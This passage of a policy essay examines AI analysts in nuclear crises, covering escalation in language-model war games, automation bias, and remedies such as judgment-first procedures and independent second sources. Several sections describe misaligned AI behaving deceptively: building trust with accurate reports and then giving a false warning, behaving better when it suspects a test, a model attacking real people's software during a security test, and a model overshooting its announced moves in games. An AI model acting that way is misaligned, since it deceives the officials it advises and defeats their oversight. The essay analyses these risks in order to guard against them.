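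Other rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Players in one scenario were told that success required "decisive nuclear action". League and Dawson ran their own game, in which two nuclear powers with a border dispute found ways to avoid war, even after one of them received new tactical weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when League and Dawson gave that side the goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. They suspect that escalation comes from the goals players are given, but they ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's players chose from a menu, so League and Dawson can't say which difference mattered.

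Panda and Reddie suggest that the cause is the models' training data, since the literature on nuclear strategy contains many threats and much less about how to back down. They also argue that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a crisis. That is a strong objection to using such games to predict human wars, but a weaker one here, since an AI analyst would be a model.

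A more serious problem is that Payne's models played leaders, not analysts. A leader's decision to strike depends on what she wants as well as what she believes, while an analyst's job is only to help her get the beliefs right. Models seem less likely to choose nuclear use when they act as advisers. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, and the model that recommended actual use most often did so in only 1.9%.

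The forecasts Payne's models made before each move are closer to an analyst's work. Claude was the best forecaster, and about two-thirds of its predictions were within 50 points of the opponent's actual move, on a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000. But 6% of its forecasts underestimated the move by 200 points or more.

The models forecast well in games without a deadline but sometimes failed badly in games with one. GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in only 17% of its games without a deadline, but in every game with one. On the last turn of one deadline game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it threatened and predicted a conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2 chose multiple nuclear strikes. An AI analyst that had learned an adversary's habits in quiet years could make the same mistake, although 21 games between three models can't show how likely that is.

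### Accidental errors and errors chosen by the AI

An accidental error comes from missing data, noise or a flaw in the system. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could also make an error because the error served those aims. Before that, it might have good reason to report accurately so that people would keep using it. Double agents similarly pass on true information so that the enemy will believe them when they lie.

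Calibrated reliance, in which an official matches her trust to an AI's record, offers no protection against a system that reports accurately for years and then deliberately gives a false report. She will trust the system most after those years of accurate reports, and might then act on the false one.

More correct answers would not solve the problem. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that the AI analyst is misaligned in this way. A well-aligned system gets 98% of routine questions right, and so does a misaligned one that gains nothing by failing them. Each correct answer is equally likely from either system, so after 10,000 routine questions the chance of misalignment is still 1%. If a misaligned system would give a false warning in half of all serious crises, that 1% chance adds half a percentage point to the chance of a false warning in any such crisis, which is five times the hypothetical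 detector's false-alarm rate.

Nobody knows the real probability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges it "very unlikely" that the company has missed a severe and pervasive misalignment in its models. That may be reassuring enough for most uses, but in the example above a 1% chance outweighed the accidental errors.

There is good evidence that models sometimes act against their developers' intentions. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Officials therefore could not establish an AI analyst's reliability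 just by asking it what it would do. The incident did not involve falsified intelligence, and it does not show that the model had been waiting for an opportunity.

Developers look for misalignment by giving models chances to misbehave in tests. These tests are less informative if a model can recognise them and behave differently. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that alignment is not solved, and the institute has found that models often suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by describing the task as part of a benchmark of behaviour. An evaluator who saw only the 7% would have greatly underestimated how often the model cheats, though the experiment was quick and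 peralice calls the findings tentative.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is not in itself a sign of bad intentions, and it may not change how the model behaves. Another blogger, cheema (2026), complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic has published little about how far this awareness changes its latest model's behaviour, or in which direction. Until developers can measure the effect, a clean test record is mainly evidence of how a model behaves when it suspects it is being tested.

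A model could also mistake a real crisis for a test. Almost every nuclear crisis that people have asked language models to handle has been imaginary, so a real one might look like another exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. An AI analyst that made this mistake might treat a president's question as part of a war game.

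In Payne's games, Claude followed a pattern much like the double agent's. Its low-severity actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at the most severe levels it went further than it had announced 60% of the time. An opponent who judged its honesty by its early moves would have been misled. However, Claude was playing a leader in a game that allowed bluffing, and it deceived a rival, not the people it worked for. The games show that a model can behave this way, but they don't establish that an AI analyst would deceive the people it advises.

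Governments rely on human analysts even though they can lie. But a disloyal analyst's colleagues usually have different backgrounds and loyalties, and they may notice that something is wrong. If several agencies use copies of the same misaligned model, the copies would not provide this check on one another, because they would all be misaligned in the same way.

### When one AI shapes both the prior belief and the alarm

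Copies of one model can also share accidental errors. League and Dawson note that every instance of a model has the same biases, so running it a thousand times can give a very precise but wrong answer. In a nuclear crisis, the same model might write reports on the adversary's intentions and help interpret sensor data. If the president then heard that the adversary had been preparing to attack and that missiles were on their way, he or she might treat these as two separate pieces of evidence, though both relied on the same model.

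Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, and that in a real attack the AI would always report both the preparations and the launch. When no attack is coming, it wrongly reports preparations on 1% of occasions and mistakes a harmless flash for a launch on 0.1%. If these errors are independent, they occur together on one quiet occasion in 100,000. But suppose that after the AI has wrongly concluded that the adversary is preparing, it reads doubtful flashes in that light and mistakes one for a launch 5% of the time. Both errors then occur together on one quiet occasion in 2,000:

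| Relation between the two errors | How often both occur when no attack is coming | Chance of a real attack when the AI reports both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| Wrong report makes a wrong reading more likely | 1 in 2,000 | 17% |

The president would hear the same two statements in both cases. If she assumed the errors were independent, she would think an attack was almost certain when it was probably not happening.

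People can reasonably use their beliefs about an adversary to interpret an unclear signal, as Petrov did. But the interpretation then includes those beliefs, so anyone who combines it with a separate report of the same beliefs counts them twice.

If the AI is misaligned, the second statement might add no evidence. An AI trying to convince the president that a false alarm was real could first give her a week of false reports made to agree with the alarm. A language model could also write a fluent explanation for each one.

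### The case for heeding an AI that urges restraint

These problems do not justify ignoring AI analysts altogether, because people also misjudge nuclear crises. A bad intelligence report or an adviser's obsession may convince a leader that an attack is coming, and an accurate AI could be the only participant to disagree. Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest that an AI adviser could counter groupthink by challenging leaders' assumptions and making sure they have considered the main alternatives. It might also make them less likely to fixate on the first option they hear or on the latest news.

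Suppose a president who already fears an attack receives an alarm and puts the chance that it is real at 91%. An AI analyst then reports, from separate evidence, that no attack is under way. If the AI is ten times as likely to report this when there is no attack as when there is one, the president's estimate should fall to about 50%. A president who distrusts every AI report would stay at 91% and might launch.

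Mistaken warnings and mistaken reassurances also have different consequences. Launching on a false warning starts a nuclear war. If the warning is true, launching would not stop the warheads already on their way, and a country with missile submarines could still retaliate later. Such a country can sensibly require less evidence to follow an AI's advice to wait than it would to launch. The argument is much weaker for a state like North Korea, which might lose its ability to respond if it waited.

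The LessWrong critique of Payne's study goes further and describes hypothetical nuclear treaties that would give a third party's AI a check or veto over human escalation, but no power to start or escalate anything. A misaligned AI in that role could not order an attack, but it could block a justified response. An adversary planning a first strike would also have a strong reason to tamper with the AI.

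It is uncertain whether current models would urge restraint when they should. Payne's models never chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing, even when they were losing. When a model used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further, its opponent de-escalated only 18% of the time. But a newer version of Gemini recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, and League and Dawson's players found peaceful solutions until one of them had a dispute to win. A government that tells its AI analyst to help it prevail may therefore get less cautious advice than one that asks only what the adversary is doing.

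An AI's advice to wait is most valuable when it points to something people can check for themselves. During the false alarm of 1979, for instance, software that compared the incoming data with stored exercises might have found a match. An officer could then have looked for a test tape without needing to know whether the software had a good record. A misaligned AI could still mislead an officer by choosing which true facts to mention. In a real attack, it might mention that a radar was silent but not that the radar was under repair.

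## What reduces misplaced reliance

Organisations can try to get people to check an AI's claims for themselves more often, as an officer does when she traces a false alarm to a test tape. They can train people, change the order in which people see information, redesign software or add a second opinion. Each of these methods can also do harm, because someone who grows suspicious of every AI report will reject true warnings along with false ones. Few tests measure both how often people accept false warnings and how often they reject true ones.

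### Training people on a system's errors

Before people use a system, trainers try to change what they expect from it so that they keep checking it. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults that the alarm missed, while others only heard that failures might happen. Those who had experienced the misses later monitored the alarm more closely and made fewer omission errors, but they did not check the aid's diagnoses more or make fewer commission errors.

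They seem to have learned to doubt only the function they had seen fail. An official who has seen an AI analyst miss a mobilisation in an exercise may therefore watch for other misses but still believe a false report of an attack. Exercises would need to include both misses and false reports.

People also have to notice the failures. In Tao's simulated crises, where participants learned each outcome, a single clear failure cancelled the rise in launches. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly read from companies' emissions tables. Whether the first three figures were all wrong or all right made no difference to how the workers handled the next seven. Perhaps many of them missed the early errors.

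Warning people that an AI makes mistakes can reduce their reliance on its wrong advice. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to classify pictures of imaginary tissue by which of two colours was more common. An AI gave wrong advice on every sample with one mix of colours. Among 175 students, those who had read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time misclassified 13% of these samples, compared with 29% for those who had read nothing about its accuracy. In a second experiment, with 198 online participants, a general warning that AI can be biased and mistaken reduced these errors from about 30% to 17%. On equally difficult samples where the AI was right, both groups made errors about 6% of the time, so the warning did not make people reject good advice.

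However, anyone could check this AI by looking at the colours. An official reading an AI report on a foreign leader's intentions has no similar way to check it, and the same warning might only make her discount every report. In a third experiment, people who had both the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The newer results suggest that they can reduce it, at least among students and online workers on easy tasks. Evidence about officials is weaker because the West Point cadets were not randomly assigned to their education, and the officials who took Friedman's two-minute training had no AI adviser.

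### Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's

If an official records her own estimate of the chance of an attack before opening an AI analyst's report, the report can't influence that estimate, though it can still influence her final one. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the chance that each defendant was guilty as high, medium or low. In the last case, an AI's assessment contradicted the witnesses. Of the people who gave their own rating before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% agreed with the witnesses, compared with 37% of those who gave their rating afterwards.

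The people who had rated the case first then saw the AI's assessment and had to confirm or change their rating. Only 43% of them still gave the right answer, compared with 34% at the same step in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases, three of them with wrong AI assessments. When they could see the AI's assessments, 31% of those who had judged first got all three right, compared with 30% of the others.

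Few people adopted the AI's answer. In the first experiment, 17% did so, 39% gave the right answer, and the rest, nearly half, settled on "medium", much like an official who compromises at 45%. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment on food choices by Buçinca and colleagues in which people who decided first followed wrong advice less often, so deciding first may work better on some tasks than on others. Neither of Agudo's experiments shows whether deciding first also makes people reject right advice more often.

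The written estimate still helps colleagues, who can see that the official moved from 20% to 45% and ask what new evidence persuaded her. Agudo and colleagues suggest that people should decide first and use AI as a second opinion, with someone else examining any disagreement. But a minister relies on her staff for the information behind her first judgment, and if AI wrote the only page they give her, that judgment won't be independent of the AI.

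### Accountability for accuracy

Skitka and her colleagues later found that students made fewer automation errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Other attempts to raise the personal stakes have had less effect. In *Check the box!*, the experiment on selecting job applicants, Kupfer and colleagues found that stressing people's responsibility made no significant difference to how thoroughly they checked. Beck and colleagues offered some of their workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, but the bonus changed neither how often they accepted wrong figures nor how often they rejected right ones. The bonus may have been too small, or the workers may already have been doing their best.

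People who use a system in their own profession have more at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identifies four studies that found no automation bias, and all four tested experts on tasks from their own work. The absence of bias may reflect the experts' knowledge as much as their sense of responsibility. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes only that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with accountability and other factors.

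Officials' reliance on AI also depends on which decisions they have to justify. An official who is questioned only when she ignores the AI has a reason to follow it even when she doubts it. To reward accuracy, reviewers would have to examine a sample of her decisions to accept AI reports as well as her decisions to reject them. They should also judge each decision on the evidence she had at the time, not on the outcome.

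### Checks that the software requires

Software can require a person to complete a step before continuing, and the effect depends on which choice that step makes harder. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, some workers could reject the AI's figure with one click, while others also had to enter the correct figure. The extra step made workers accept more of the wrong figures but reject fewer of the right ones. Overall accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

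The step therefore made people more likely to accept recommendations, but no better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones. A targeting program that requires a written reason to reject a target but only a click to approve one would probably have the same effect. Requiring a reason for both would remove the imbalance but take more time.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings with and without a compulsory reply. Its 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation using a chatbot scripted to steer them with techniques such as flattery. They followed 72% of the manipulative recommendations without any warning and 54% when a separate AI monitoring the conversation warned them as the manipulation happened. When they also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed 63%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other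 results. These figures cover only manipulative recommendations, so the warnings might also have made people less likely to follow honest ones.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment on assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of forced reflection failed to reduce the AI's influence on 373 participants. One reason may be that software can require people to take an action without ensuring that they pay attention. Kahn and colleagues report that a driver using Tesla's Autopilot died in 2016 after watching a film and ignoring repeated alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In late 2023 Tesla issued a software update for two million cars that made the alerts more prominent, and within months American regulators were investigating whether the update was adequate.

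### Prompts to argue the opposite

Another approach is to make people look for reasons the AI might be wrong. The test closest to an intelligence official's work is a doctoral experiment with 156 participants on military cyber-intelligence tasks. The evidence came from intercepted signals, images and public sources, and varied in ambiguity. The experiment compared no prompt with three kinds of prompt: adversarial questioning, which challenges the AI's conclusion; requests to generate alternative scenarios; and aids for reasoning about probability. Adversarial questioning worked best, raising accuracy by 13 percentage points, and it helped most when the evidence was ambiguous.

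That is a large gain, but accuracy can rise because people reject more wrong advice, accept more right advice, or both. The experiment also had 24 combinations of prompt, source and ambiguity. If each participant had worked under only one, each combination would have had six or seven people, too few to say much about it.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) shows that the wording of a prompt given to reviewers can matter. In the study, 214 online participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, three of which contained a deliberate mistake. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both and some did neither. Those who examined assumptions missed the fewest mistakes, and those who considered changes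 missed the most. But neither group differed significantly from people given no prompt, and the groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected sound work.

Even the advantage of examining assumptions is uncertain. The group that did so was the most accurate in the raw results but the least accurate in the adjusted analysis. Participants found the two prompts together more helpful than either alone, although the combination did not significantly improve their accuracy. An agency that chose its procedures by asking analysts what they found helpful could therefore choose ones that do not make them more accurate.

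A good question about an AI's conclusion sends people back to the evidence. If an AI analyst reports that a neighbouring state is preparing to attack, a colleague could ask what satellites would show if this were an exercise, and whether anyone has looked. Asking the same AI to argue the other side is a weaker test, because a language model can write a persuasive case for either answer.

### A second analyst or a second AI

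A second opinion is most valuable when the two sources make different mistakes. If each is wrong in 1% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of cases, or one in 10,000. If both depend on the same mistranslated phone call, they will be wrong together. The table keeps each source's error rate at 1% and varies how many of its errors come from a cause that misleads both:

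| Share of each source's errors with a common cause | How often both are wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 900 |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 |
| 90% | about 1 in 110 |
| 99% | about 1 in 101 |

A second source is much less useful as a check if even a small share of its errors have the same cause as the first source's. When a tenth of the errors have a common cause, the two sources are wrong together about 11 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

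Adding a second person who uses the same aid may do little to reduce misplaced reliance. It made little difference in Skitka's flight simulator, and Parasuraman and Manzey's review found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. The doctoral project on cyber-intelligence also simulated how errors spread through organisations. In the simulation, how easily biased judgments passed between people predicted escalation better than the AI's accuracy did, although such simulations depend heavily on their assumptions.

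People and AI systems can still complement each other. In 50 exercises from the same project, analysts detected 46% of attempts to deceive them, an AI detected 39%, and the two together detected 71%. Two independent detectors with the same individual rates would have caught 67% if either could raise the alarm, so the analysts and the AI seem to have had largely different weaknesses. But detection rates don't include false alarms, which increase when either source can raise the alarm.

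Requiring both sources to agree, however, increases the chance of missing a real attack. If each detects 95% of real attacks and their misses are independent, both will detect the same attack only about 90% of the time. A government might therefore let either source trigger further checks but require both to agree before anyone considers a launch.

To keep the sources independent, the second analyst should work from different data and give an answer before seeing the first answer. A second AI should be a different model. Two companies may still have trained their models on much of the same text, so evaluators would need to measure how often the models fail on the same cases.

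### Rules that require a human decision

The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI calls on states to train people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias" (quoted in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin). Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, but it is not legally binding. A May 2025 draft from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons also calls on states to detect, correct or reduce the bias as far as possible. In May 2026, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin wrote that states were still trying to work out which methods do this best.

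American policy on military AI requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not always mean a person at the controls. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because the computer controls the aircraft more safely.

The rules for nuclear weapons are stricter. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. Unlike the 2024 planning guidance, this principle covers only what happens after the president decides. Biden and Xi made a joint statement in November 2024, two months before Biden left office, and Erskine and Miller still listed it among the main commitments in 2026. It is not a treaty and gives neither country a way to inspect the other's systems.

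A government could follow all these rules and still have no judgment independent of the AI. If an operator approves the software's classification of a flash at a glance, and everyone above relies on that approval, people have acted at every step but examined only the AI's conclusion.

Something similar may happen in Catalan prisons, where officials use a program called RisCanvi to assess inmates' risk of reoffending. Agudo and colleagues report that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it rated as high-risk went on to reoffend. This low rate of disagreement does not prove that officials defer, because most ratings may be low and uncontroversial. But officials confirm or change the program's rating without first giving their own, and the program does not show them the 18% figure. In Britain, people decided to prosecute 736 sub-postmasters, who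 ran local post offices, based on faulty accounting software. Kahn and colleagues describe that scandal as a notable case of automation bias.

Kahn argues that merely placing a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. Vicente and Matute point out that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI in high-impact uses but does not define adequate oversight. A more useful rule would specify what evidence the person must see besides the AI's conclusion, how long she must have to examine it, and who can confirm afterwards that she did. She would also need the authority to reject the AI's conclusion without first proving it wrong.

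### What can still work in minutes

During a nuclear alarm, the president may have two or three minutes to decide. Most of the work behind each remedy therefore has to happen beforehand:

| Remedy | Before a crisis | During the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Training on errors | Hold exercises with missed attacks and false warnings | Recognise a familiar kind of failure |
| Judgment first | Record regular estimates of the chance of attack, made without AI | Read out the latest estimate before the AI's |
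| Accountability | Review decisions to accept as well as reject AI reports | Keep a record of what each person saw |
| Required check | Choose one decisive check and practise it | Ask whether satellites and radars have each reported a launch |
| Arguing the opposite | List innocent causes and the evidence for each | Have one officer report which causes remain possible |
| Second source | Set up separate data, software and staff | Compare two answers that are already available |

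The president cannot find out in two minutes whether the same software processed the satellite and radar data, but a commander who already knows can tell the president in one sentence. Similarly, a warning about the AI's error rate is of little use unless someone has already measured that rate and decided how the president should respond to it.

Switching the AI off when an alarm sounds would not restore independent judgment. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, participants later classified samples without the AI. Those who had received no warning repeated the AI's characteristic mistake about 28% of the time, compared with 14% for those who had been warned. An official who has read an AI analyst's reports for months may likewise keep their assessment of the adversary after it is switched off. Some staff should therefore estimate the chance of an attack every week without reading those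 reports, and more often as a crisis develops.

None of these experiments tested a remedy on senior officials who had only minutes to make a real decision. Results from unhurried volunteers may not apply to them, particularly since *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task. A government could test the procedures in the table by running the same simulated alarms with many teams of officers, some with a prepared check and some without. In some scenarios the alarm would be false, and in others an attack would be under way. The government could also give its leaders more time to decide by keeping forces that can survive a first strike and planning not to launch on a warning alone.
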